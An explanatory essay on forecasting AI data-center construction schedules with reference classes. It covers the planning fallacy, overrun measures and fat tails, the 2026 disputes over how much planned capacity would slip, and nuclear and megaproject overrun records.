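# Megaproject or modular build: choosing a reference class for forecasting AI data-center schedules

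## Reference classes, delay and the parts of an AI campus

Companies that build AI data centers often announce an opening date, and investors, grid planners and people who forecast AI progress have to decide how much to trust it. Suppose a company clears land for an AI campus, meaning one or more buildings of AI chips that share an operator and a power supply, and promises a gigawatt of power capacity in two years. (A gigawatt is about what the city of Seattle draws on average.) What date should an outsider expect?

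Two years is a plausible forecast for a large AI data center. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, and its *AI data centers* puts the largest of them at under two years from empty land to operation. But GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported timelines in Epoch's database from just over one year to about 3.6 years, and some of those end dates were forecasts because the database includes sites still under construction. OpenAI announced that two of its sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. However, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Texas, and that plans can change even after construction starts.

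An outsider could look for weak points in the company's plan, or set the plan aside for a while and ask how late similar projects usually run. Reference class forecasting takes the second approach systematically, predicting a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of a group of similar projects, called the reference class.

### The planning fallacy

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For a campus, the singular information might be a signed turbine order or a photograph of steel going up. The distributional information is a list of earlier projects with their promised and actual dates. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and give distributional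 information too little weight. As a result, they underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have watched their own earlier plans slip. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but the error often persists when underestimating carries a penalty.

Projects run late partly because many different things can delay them. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and bad weather doesn't stop work. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Suppose a schedule faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing a delay. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the project will be late roughly two times in three. Planners who allow extra time for such problems usually add too little because they anchor on the original date. Kahneman and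 Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take, rather than trying to predict how this one might fail. Later writers call this the outside view, and call the study of the project's own details the inside view.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how Kahneman made this mistake himself. He was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum, and its members, including a curriculum expert, privately guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess but had not used it. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

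The 40% who gave up matter as much as the seven years. A reference class of only completed projects leaves them out, so a forecaster who uses one has to estimate the chance of cancellation separately.

Researchers disagree about why promised dates tend to be too early. Bent Flyvbjerg, who turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a working method for transport planning, blames both optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately skew their estimates to win approval or funding. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mixed evidence for optimism bias. Some researchers blame complexity and ordinary error, and a few found that estimators were too pessimistic.

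An outsider mostly doesn't need to know why past projects were late, because the record of their outcomes already includes the effects of every cause. But Cantarelli and colleagues note that a sponsor who expects others to apply a correction can lower the first estimate to offset it. If promoters of AI campuses have stronger reasons to name an early date than the promoters in the reference class had, a correction based on that class will be too small.

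### The three steps

Flyvbjerg gives the procedure as follows:

1. Choose a class of past projects. It should be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough that its members really resemble the new project.
2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes in that class: how many projects finished on time, how many ran 10% over, how many ran 100% over.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The third step takes more judgment than it seems to. By default, the forecaster assumes that the new project will do no better and no worse than its class. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) states this assumption and then allows adjustments. Kahneman and Tversky's original version had five steps, and the extra ones dealt with how much to adjust. The forecaster also makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, then judges how well such estimates have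 predicted results in the past. The final forecast falls between the class average and the intuitive estimate, and the worse such estimates have predicted results, the closer it is to the average. For example, if the class average is 12 months late and a site visit suggests two, the forecast is still 12 months late if impressions from site visits have never predicted anything.

The details of a particular project sometimes deserve weight in a forecast. The AI company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. No reference class of ordinary construction projects would have led a forecaster to expect a build that fast.

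Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their forecasting procedure. The later evidence in Cantarelli and colleagues' review is mostly favorable. Tests on 420 completed building projects in Turkey found that the method improved cost forecasts. However, a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate, and a long case study of a Danish public megaproject found no improvement. Much of this research concerns cost, so it supports using the method for schedules less strongly. In a comparison with two other techniques, the method did best only when the past projects closely resembled the new one, a finding that applies to both cost and schedule forecasts.

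### Measuring delay, and the trouble with averages

To compare projects of different lengths, forecasters express lateness as a proportion:

schedule overrun = (actual duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration

A campus with a 24-month plan that takes 30 months has an overrun of (30 − 24) ÷ 24, or 25%. Kahneman and Tversky preferred estimating overruns to estimating totals because asking what a project will cost draws attention to its peculiarities. Asking how far it will exceed its budget draws attention instead to how realistic planners tend to be, which is something very different projects have in common. The same reasoning applies to time. But a percentage doesn't show how long the plan was. Six months' delay is a 50% overrun on a one-year plan and 5% on a ten-year plan, so percentages from slow projects may not apply well to fast ones.

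Studies also define overruns differently. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) divides the actual value by the estimate, so the 30-month campus would score 1.25. That is a 25% overrun, and misreading it as 125% would overstate the delay fivefold.

Averaging the projects' numbers is not enough. Here are two invented sets of ten campuses, all with 24-month plans.

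| | Delay of each project, in months | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Set B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 45 | 6 | 1.5 | 45 |

Both sets have a mean overrun of 25%. That figure describes most of the projects in Set A quite well but almost none in Set B, where eight of the ten finish no more than three months late and one takes almost six years in total. Without the worst project in each set, the mean overrun drops to 5.7 months in Set A and 1.7 months in Set B.

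Set A looks like a sample from a thin-tailed distribution and Set B like a sample from a fat-tailed one, although ten projects are too few to prove either. In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of a delay falls at least exponentially as the delay grows, while in a fat-tailed one it falls more slowly, for example by a fixed factor each time the delay doubles.

In an invented example, a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution both give a 10% chance of a delay longer than six months. The thin-tailed chance falls by a factor of 2.5 with every further six months, and the fat-tailed chance falls by the same factor each time the length of the delay doubles. Both then give a 4% chance of a delay longer than a year, and a forecaster with a modest sample would struggle to tell them apart. But the chance of a delay longer than four years is under 0.02% in the thin-tailed distribution and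 0.64% in the fat-tailed one, about 40 times as high.

Real projects do show fat tails. The IT study found one in both costs and schedules. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, found another in the cost of the Olympic Games. The mean overrun was 172% and the median 118%, while Montreal in 1976 reached 720%. They warn that under a fat tail even the mean is unreliable, because in a sample of ordinary size the next extreme case can shift it a long way.

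A company that has rented space on the promised campus must decide how much substitute computing to arrange. The mean delay is six months in both sets, which is little help. Flyvbjerg's rule of thumb in *How Big Things Get Done* is to set aside contingency for about 80% of the distribution and find ways to prevent or soften the rest. Covering eight projects out of ten takes a buffer of seven months in Set A but only three in Set B, even though Set B has the fatter tail. If the buffer runs out, a tenant in Set A waits another month or two at most, while a tenant in Set B could wait another 42 months and would have been better off with a second site or a contract that allowed it to leave.

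### One campus, many classes

All of this assumes that somebody has already picked the right reference class. A gigawatt campus in Texas is a megaproject, a data center, a large IT system and a row of similar buildings full of factory-made equipment. It may also be a gas-fired power project. Each description picks out a different set of past projects, with a different record. Pressurized water reactors, the most common type in Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecasting*, ran 61% over schedule on average, which would stretch a promised 24 months to nearly 39. Solar farms, which repeat one small unit many times, are among the more reliable projects in Flyvbjerg's data and would keep the forecast close to 24 months.

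Philosophers call this the reference class problem: the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. They have usually treated it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it as well, including subjectivism, which defines probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster who presents the date as a personal judgment still has to base it on some comparison.

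Statistical considerations can narrow the choice of reference class but can't settle it. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the trade-off with a publisher who wants to predict a new book's sales. The distribution of sales is measured best for a very broad class of books, but those books may be too varied for the publisher to learn much about this one. Books by the same author are the natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book may be unlike any of them. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects that found the same trade-off. Matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left in each class. The choice is especially awkward for gigawatt AI campuses because the narrowest class is also very new.

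Forecasters may also be tempted to pick the class that yields the date they already believed. To guard against this, Cantarelli and colleagues repeat the sensible advice to gather a large pool of projects first and then select from it by stated criteria. They also question whether classes should be based on industry labels at all, and suggest that a class might combine project type with structural complexity, which seems more promising for AI campuses. A reactor and a data center can be late for the same reason even if they look different, and knowing what a campus consists of helps in judging whether they share one.

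### How a campus goes up

The work begins with land and permits. A developer typically needs building and water permits, as well as air-quality permits because backup diesel generators and gas turbines pollute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts permits among the most reliable sources on a company's future plans, though plans can go out of date. Land clearing soon shows up in satellite images.

The next stage is building the power supply, which includes the lines, substations, pipelines and generators that bring electricity to the site. This work usually runs alongside the rest of construction. Almost every campus connects to the grid eventually, but some start on their own generators. Abilene, for example, planned to run first on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later. OpenSpace, which sells software to builders, lists buying transformers and switchgear (the equipment that routes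 and interrupts high-voltage current) before earthworks, because delivery can take years.

The building shell follows, with foundations, frame, walls and roof. A campus with its roofs on can look nearly finished from outside while the electrical and cooling equipment still has to be installed. Cooling is harder on an AI campus than in an ordinary data center. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a typical rack elsewhere. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and carries the heat to large cooling units outside.

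After that, technicians install the racks of chips and the network that joins them into a cluster, which works as one computer. Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation, the day the first part of a campus runs computing load. That allowance covers interior fit-out, racks and network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch moves its estimated date later until there is evidence of both. The last step is commissioning, when engineers test whether power, cooling and computers work together under load. Mastt's *Data Center Construction*, a software vendor's guide, also puts final commissioning last.

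In Epoch's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power (the power available to the computing equipment alone) costs $38 billion: $26 billion for servers and network, and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. About two thirds of the spending therefore goes to factory-made equipment that arrives near the end of the build. A campus could resemble a modular build in its spending but still have to wait for a permit or a power line, as a megaproject would.

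An AI campus also opens in phases. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene can draw about 147 megawatts, so the site needs seven of them to pass a gigawatt. Each building needs its own shell, fit-out and testing, but all of them may depend on the same permits and power supply. The first can be running months or years before the last, and a setback can delay one phase without delaying another. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, construction of the second phase paused in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would be operational in January 2028 and called the campus's completion date unclear.

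## Deciding which date to forecast and which promise to measure it against

A campus that opens in phases has several opening dates, and its owner may have promised more than one date for each phase. Before calling the campus late, a forecaster has to pick one event and one promise to compare it with. Analysts spent much of 2026 arguing about whether half of the year's new data centers would be late, and a good part of the argument came from making these two choices differently.

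### What counts as opening

The earliest candidate date is usually handover, the day a developer hands a finished building to its tenant, before all the chips are running. First operation is next, followed by the day the campus passes a stated number of megawatts, and then the day the whole site is finished. A landlord may care most about handover, but someone forecasting AI progress probably wants one of the later dates.

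Epoch AI uses three milestones when it compares build times:

- **Construction kickoff:** the start of visible land clearing or construction, according to satellite images or local permits.
- **First operational:** the first sign of live electrical load or operation, which Epoch infers from official documents, or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment.
- **1 GW threshold:** the earliest point at which the site's total facility power reaches a gigawatt.

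None of these milestones marks the completion of the whole campus. A site planned at two gigawatts can pass the third with half its capacity still missing.

The first-operational date may also be only Epoch's default estimate, 150 days after the roof is finished. A forecast question that relies on this date could therefore resolve without anyone having seen evidence of a running computer. The gigawatt date is approximate too, because permits and clear images arrive irregularly. By the time an update shows that a site has passed one gigawatt, the site may already have 1.2 or 1.5. Some companies also call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, while others mean that its first clusters are online.

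The forecast date also depends on whether the target counts facility power or IT power. Facility power is all the electricity a site can use, including cooling, so it is always larger than IT power, which is what the computers use. Suppose cooling and other overheads add 25% to the computers' demand. A gigawatt of facility power then supports 800 megawatts of IT power, and a gigawatt of IT power needs 1.25 gigawatts of facility power. If the campus adds a building with 125 megawatts of facility power every two months, it reaches the IT target four months after the facility target, so a forecaster who confuses the two will be four months off even if construction goes to plan.

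Outsiders can't always measure either figure precisely. Epoch estimates power partly from a site's cooling equipment, and going by the equipment's specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on fan speed. In practice, the estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch knew the real capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had some other figure to compare. But even a factor of 1.5 is a large error when judging whether a site has passed a particular threshold.

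Confusing a first phase with a whole campus causes the largest errors. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas and said that 50 megawatts would be running by the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that some public estimates put all 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, 24 times what the company had promised.

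### Promises that move

Here is an invented campus that reaches first operation on October 1, 2027. Its owner has promised that event four times.

| Occasion of the promise | Day of the promise | Promised date | Delay | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | January 1, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 9 months | 38% |
| Signed lease | July 1, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 6 months | 29% |
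| Start of construction | January 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | 3 months | 17% |
| Latest guidance to investors | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 | None | 0% |

All four rows are correct, and a company and its critics could each quote one honestly. A forecaster has to measure past delays against the same kind of promise that the company has made. Someone reading a new press release needs to know how late past projects ran against their own press releases. A record that measures delays from the start of construction would make the forecast too early.

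A drawback of press announcements is that many of the projects are still at a very early stage. GlobalData, which runs a commercial database of construction projects, counted 583 data center projects announced in 2025. By June 2026, 90% of them had not reached construction, and GlobalData rated only 6% of those as highly likely to do so, according to two of its analysts in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). Most weren't late, since a large AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build. But 149 projects announced in 2023 had not started either.

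A signed contract is a better baseline where its terms are public, because missing the date can cost somebody money. Anthropic could pull out of a $45 billion deal with the British firm Nscale if Nscale fails to finance its West Virginia data center or misses the delivery deadline, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026).

The start of construction is an attractive baseline because outsiders can see it, but it leaves out the time a project spends waiting for permits and power before anyone clears land, as well as every project that never gets that far. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the whole process can take more than four years from buying the land.

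Measuring against the latest company guidance makes delays look smallest, because a company that postpones far enough can still finish ahead of its new date. SynMax, which monitors building sites by satellite, complains in *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* that companies announce dates years ahead and then quietly shift them, so it now records both the original date and the current one. In September 2025, SynMax (2025) found that about 22% of the 35 gigawatts due in 2025 and 2026 was running behind "their current timelines". That count excludes any delays already built into revised dates. *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) measured progress against earnings guidance or dates from SynMax's data partner, IIR Energy. It found several projects ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, while about 4.5 gigawatts had moved to late 2027.

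Some dates may never have been forecasts. In December 2025, SynMax (2025) described a growing concern that companies were using 2027 as a placeholder. If they were, that would be a mild case of the strategic misrepresentation that Flyvbjerg describes.

### How much of 2026 would slip?

The argument began on February 24, 2026, when the research firm Sightline Climate published a survey of 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts, all announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling 16 gigawatts, were due to open that year. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline Climate (2026) concluded that 30–50% of the capacity planned worldwide for 2026 was unlikely to come online by the end of the year. Sightline sells data to utilities, energy companies and investors, and it repeated the estimate in March to launch a newsletter for them.

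Sightline's forecast was less gloomy than it sounds. If 50–70% of the 16 gigawatts came online, that would be 8 to 11 gigawatts, and even the low end would be a record, since nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025. Reaching that range would require 3 to 6 gigawatts with no visible construction in February to be running by December. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline thought such projects would need a dramatic acceleration.

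Sightline's 30–50% estimate referred to capacity, but *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported it as a share of projects. The figure for the year before changed in the same way, from 26% of expected capacity in Sightline's statement to 26% of 110 projects in Latitude Media (2026). The two shares can differ widely. If nine sites have 50 megawatts each and a tenth site has one gigawatt, a delay at the largest site affects 10% of the projects but 69% of the capacity.

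In April, Bloomberg reported Sightline's figures for the US alone, with 12 gigawatts due and about a third of that under construction. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026) summarized this as about half of the year's US data centers facing delay or cancellation. TechSpot (2026) also wrote "delayed or canceled" and applied the 30–50% to the US, but kept the worldwide total of 16 gigawatts. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) repeated the estimate and credited it to a firm called Currence. The figures were identical to those in the February survey, including the 777 sites, so this was almost certainly the same survey rather than an independent estimate.

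SynMax separately estimated that almost 40% of US data-center projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. The *Financial Times* reported the estimate on April 16, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, and Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) gives the due date and length of delay. SynMax works out a likely opening date from when land is cleared, when the first structure goes up and how long earlier builds took. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy denied that their Texas sites were late. SynMax sells its tracking to investors and suppliers, and its post about the *Financial Times* story ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration.

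SynMax and Sightline define lateness differently, so the overlap between the 40% and 30–50% estimates doesn't mean they confirm each other. Sightline counts a site as on time if its capacity arrives before the year ends. A site due in March 2026 that opens in September is therefore on time by Sightline's test but late by SynMax's. The reverse is true of a site due in December that opens the following February. One estimate also covers only the US, while the other covers the world.

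### The denominator

SemiAnalysis replied to the Bloomberg version on June 18, arguing that Sightline's list was far too short and contained the wrong projects. By its own count from satellite images, the two biggest hyperscalers (giant cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction together. Sightline's list also included a 5-gigawatt "Data City" announced by Energy Abundance, with 300 megawatts due in 2026. Satellite images showed no work on the site, and the company's website had little on it besides a contact button. SemiAnalysis never expected such projects in 2026, so it doesn't count them as delayed.

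As evidence, SemiAnalysis offered its own forecasts of North American capacity at the end of 2026. Over six months, its forecast for buildings that hyperscalers construct for themselves had moved by about 1%, and its forecast for colocation, meaning space that hyperscalers and others rent from developers, had moved by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to technology companies and investors, and part of the article is behind a paywall, so it has an interest in readers believing that cheaper counts are worthless.

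The complaint that Sightline's list is too short has some outside support. In June, The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies had counted 24 gigawatts scheduled in the US for 2026, twice Sightline's US total. But half of that capacity was not yet under construction either, so the problem remained even with a fuller count.

The stable forecasts are weaker evidence than SemiAnalysis suggests. A forecast might hardly change because it is right or because its makers are slow to revise it, and only the year-end result can show which. The baselines also differ. SemiAnalysis compared its June forecast with its own forecast from six months earlier, which already discounted promises it didn't believe, while Sightline compared companies' promises with the state of their building sites. Both can be right, because SemiAnalysis may never have counted most of the bad promises. A stable total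 can also hide large changes at individual campuses, as one slips and another gets ahead. SemiAnalysis lists serious slips at well-funded sites, including an Oracle campus in New Mexico that it now expects in 2029.

SynMax (2026) then disputed SemiAnalysis's projection of 21 gigawatts for the year. It objected that the land for about 2 of those gigawatts had not been cleared, and that several more gigawatts would have to be completed before their median predicted dates. SynMax expected 14 to 16 gigawatts and wrote that it had thought so all year. But in an undated post on construction trends, it had put the likely figure at around 10 gigawatts, down from the more than 30 that companies had once claimed for 2026.

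| Source | Area | Capacity due in 2026 | Part under construction or expected to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | World | 16 GW | 5 GW under construction |
| Sightline, through Bloomberg, April | US | 12 GW | About a third under construction |
| Jefferies, June | US | 24 GW | 12 GW under construction |
| SynMax, construction trends | US | Over 30 GW at first | About 10 GW expected |
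| SynMax, reply to SemiAnalysis | US | 21 GW, the forecast it disputed | 14–16 GW expected |

With starting totals this far apart, "half of 2026 capacity" could mean anything from 6 to 15 gigawatts in the US alone.

SynMax's check of older dates best shows how the choice of denominator affects the result. In September 2025, the dates on record implied that 11 gigawatts would come online by June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts from that list arrived on time, but 10 gigawatts came online across the wider market. An analyst who used the list to forecast total US capacity would have been only 10% too high. A tenant waiting for one of the listed sites would have had roughly even odds of getting it on time, if the sites were of similar size. An accurate forecast of total capacity is therefore poor evidence that a particular campus will open when its owner says.

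SemiAnalysis has a usable rule for excluding speculative projects. It says a project starts to leave the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits. Anyone using this rule to build a reference class has to apply it with the evidence available on the day of the promise. In hindsight it is easy to decide that a failed project was never serious, and excluding projects on that basis will make almost any industry look punctual.

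### The Oxford–Marex ratios

*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, April 2026) gives ratios of delivered to expected capacity for four markets, ranging from 38% to 70%. Forecasters need ratios like these, but the paper describes its own as illustrative. Marex, a commodities broker, funds the research program behind the paper and employs Wolf. The paper argues that commodity prices have responded to announcements that may come true late or not at all, a subject of direct interest to Marex's clients.

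The lowest ratio, 38%, is for Asia-Pacific. Its "expected" figure comes from the property firm JLL's projection that the region's capacity will grow from 32 to 57 gigawatts by 2030. Ansar and colleagues spread those 25 gigawatts evenly over six years, get about 4.2 a year, and compare this with the 1.6 gigawatts that another firm, Cushman & Wakefield, reported for 2024. But nobody promised 4.2 gigawatts for 2024, and additions that began at 1.6 gigawatts and grew by 38% a year would also total about 25 gigawatts after six years. A region exactly on course for the projection could therefore have produced this ratio.

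In North America the ratio is 58%, with about 1,750 megawatts delivered in 2024 against more than 3,000 megawatts of "construction activity". But capacity under construction includes projects due in later years. If every build takes 24 months, work starts at a steady pace and nothing is late, half of what is under construction will finish within a year. With 18-month builds, two thirds will. According to the paper, data centers take 18 to 24 months to build, so 58% is near the middle of the 50% to 67% range we would expect if every project finished on time.

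The two European rows have simpler problems. For the core markets of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the paper gets 52% by dividing deliveries in the first three quarters of 2024 (244 megawatts) by a forecast for the full year (467 megawatts). Dividing by three quarters of the forecast instead would give about 70%. The other European row, listed at 70%, is labeled "cross year" because it compares expected and delivered capacity from different years. In a growing market, last year's deliveries will normally be smaller than this year's forecast, even if every project is on time.

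So none of the four ratios gives a clean rate of on-time delivery, and only the one for the core European markets comes close. This doesn't refute the paper's wider argument, which also draws on grid queues, equipment shortages and local opposition. The press notice, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), went further than the table. Its headline gives a share of data centers, while the table measures megawatts and shows shortfalls of 30% to 62%. The paper also cites Sightline for the claim that half of the projects due in 2026 may face delays, so the Oxford paper and Sightline's report are not fully independent evidence.

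The North American figures are also out of date. The paper takes them from the property firm CBRE, which counted 6.9 gigawatts of capacity in its primary markets at the end of 2024. By mid-2026 the count had reached 10.9 gigawatts (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). If CBRE's coverage stayed the same, additions sped up from about 1.7 gigawatts a year to about 2.7.

### Cancelled projects and the autumn counts

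Delays and cancellations need separate counts because only a late campus eventually supplies computing. In February Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects, so most of the problems it expected were delays. The two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. Olivia Wang, who wrote Sightline's report, told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

Most later counts don't separate delayed projects from those that were stopped. Data Center Watch, which studies local opposition, counted at least 75 US projects, worth $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported in September that the group's count for the second quarter was 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that opponents had blocked or delayed. In October the *Financial Times*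 published a count by RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence company. According to 정, it found that at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, been withdrawn or failed to win approval so far that year. Four days later, Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, wrote that all 47 had "fallen through". Christian also cited an estimate by Bernstein, which sells research to investors, that only about 35% of planned facilities were feasible. That is a judgment about the future, so it can't serve as a base rate.

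The clearest autumn figure covers only cancellations. Relae counted 16 US data centers stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 represented $64 billion of planned investment. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of them and banned four through zoning, and that developers withdrew the other five. This is evidence that the risk of cancellation has risen. It is less clear how much computing capacity the US lost, because Relae's figures don't show how many of the 16 had power, permits or a tenant. SemiAnalysis argues that opponents often stop projects that exist only on paper but seldom stop funded ones, and that developers who lose a site usually move the project elsewhere.

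None of these autumn counts measures how much of the capacity promised for 2026 has opened, so the spring argument was still unresolved in early December.

A third possible outcome is that the project shrinks. Ansar and colleagues list OpenAI's Stargate program under "outright cancellations" because its backers had cut their near-term goal to one small data center by mid-2025, but Stargate continued building. A forecasting question about "the campus" that doesn't specify megawatts would leave people arguing over whether a smaller version counts.

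### A template for the question

A good forecast question specifies all of this before anyone gives a probability. The template below uses a gigawatt of facility power, but first operation would work as well if the question states what evidence would show it. Asking the same question for several deadlines shows how likely a long delay is.

The question is whether [named campus, at this address or under these permit numbers] will have at least 1,000 megawatts of facility power, including cooling, in operation by the end of [date]. A building counts only once it has power and cooling equipment in place and there is evidence that computers are running. A finished roof or a handover to the tenant is not enough. The baseline is [promised date], which the company gave for this same event in [document] on [day], and later guidance does not change it. The estimate from [named tracker] determines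 the answer. If there is no such estimate, the forecaster uses utility or regulatory filings, then company statements that give a figure in megawatts. If a source gives only IT power, the forecaster multiplies it by [agreed factor]. The forecaster checks the evidence 90 days after the deadline, and an event that happened before the deadline counts even if the proof appeared afterwards. If the company cancels the campus or cuts it below 1,000 megawatts, the question resolves No once the deadline passes, and the forecaster records the reason separately from delay. Capacity that moves to another site does not count, and a change of owner or tenant makes no difference.

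## Candidate class one: nuclear plants, large IT systems and other megaprojects

The most pessimistic record of past delays a forecaster could use is that of megaprojects, which are very large, largely one-off projects that usually cost a billion dollars or more. A gigawatt campus costs many times that, so it qualifies on price. It is harder to establish whether it also runs late the way megaprojects do, partly because most of the published figures cover costs rather than schedules.

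### Reactors

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared an annex on nuclear overruns for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission. The consultancy split 202 new-build reactor projects by reactor type, then tested whether region, opening date and novelty of design made a statistically significant difference, because groups that differ a lot shouldn't share a reference class. It had schedule data for 178 of the projects.

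| Reactor type | Projects | Mean schedule overrun | Median | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water | 121 | 61% | 40% | 95% |
| Boiling water | 46 | 63% | 40% | 87% |
| Pressurized heavy water | 11 | 125% | 142% | 91% |

If a data-center campus planned for 24 months overran by the same proportion as the median pressurized water reactor, it would take nearly 34 months. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) reports that about one nuclear project in five took more than twice as long as planned, an overrun that would push the same campus past four years.

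The average overrun across all 178 reactors is about 65%. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, gives the same average for 191 nuclear projects. The two datasets almost certainly overlap, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Even within the nuclear industry, the forecast depends on which reactors the forecaster includes. Japanese reactors had significantly smaller delays than reactors in any other region, and Oxford Global Projects suggests that a broad reference class for schedules might leave them out. Excluding them would make the remaining projects more alike but would also increase the forecast delay.

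Flyvbjerg and Budzier measure schedules from the decision to build until the project begins earning revenue. Their percentages therefore suit a schedule that a company promises when it commits its money, not one announced in an early press release.

A forecast based on dams depends heavily on whether the forecaster carries over the delay as a percentage or in months. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the average hydroelectric dam took 100 months and finished 27 months late, with a mean overrun of 42%. A 42% overrun would add 10 months to a 24-month campus, while a 27-month delay would more than double its schedule. Some delays, such as slow concrete work, grow with the size of the job, but others, such as a lawsuit or a failed transformer, may add about as many months to a short project as to a long one. The nuclear record can't be used to tell these two kinds of delay apart.

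### Overruns by type of project

*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives cost overruns for 25 types of project, drawn from a database of more than 16,000 projects. The table below takes the mean cost overruns for energy projects from Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* and the mean for IT from Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*. It also includes schedule figures from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2019 report, which did not cover IT.

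| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Mean schedule overrun | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 65% | 93% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 42% | 80% |
| IT | 73% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% | 36% | 76% |
| Wind power | 13% | 22% | 64% |
| Solar power | 1% | 0% | 22% |

Flyvbjerg and Gardner also report the share of projects in the tail, their term for projects at least 50% over budget, and the mean overrun of those projects. Friedemann quotes their figures for nuclear power and IT in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. In nuclear power, 55% of projects were in the tail, with a mean overrun of 204%. In IT, only 18% were, but their mean overrun was 447%.

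If 18% of IT projects averaged 447% over budget and the mean overrun for all of them was 73%, the other 82% must have averaged about 9% under budget. The same calculation for nuclear power puts the projects outside the tail about 17% over on average. So a typical nuclear plant goes over budget, while a typical IT project costs roughly what its managers said and a minority go far over budget.

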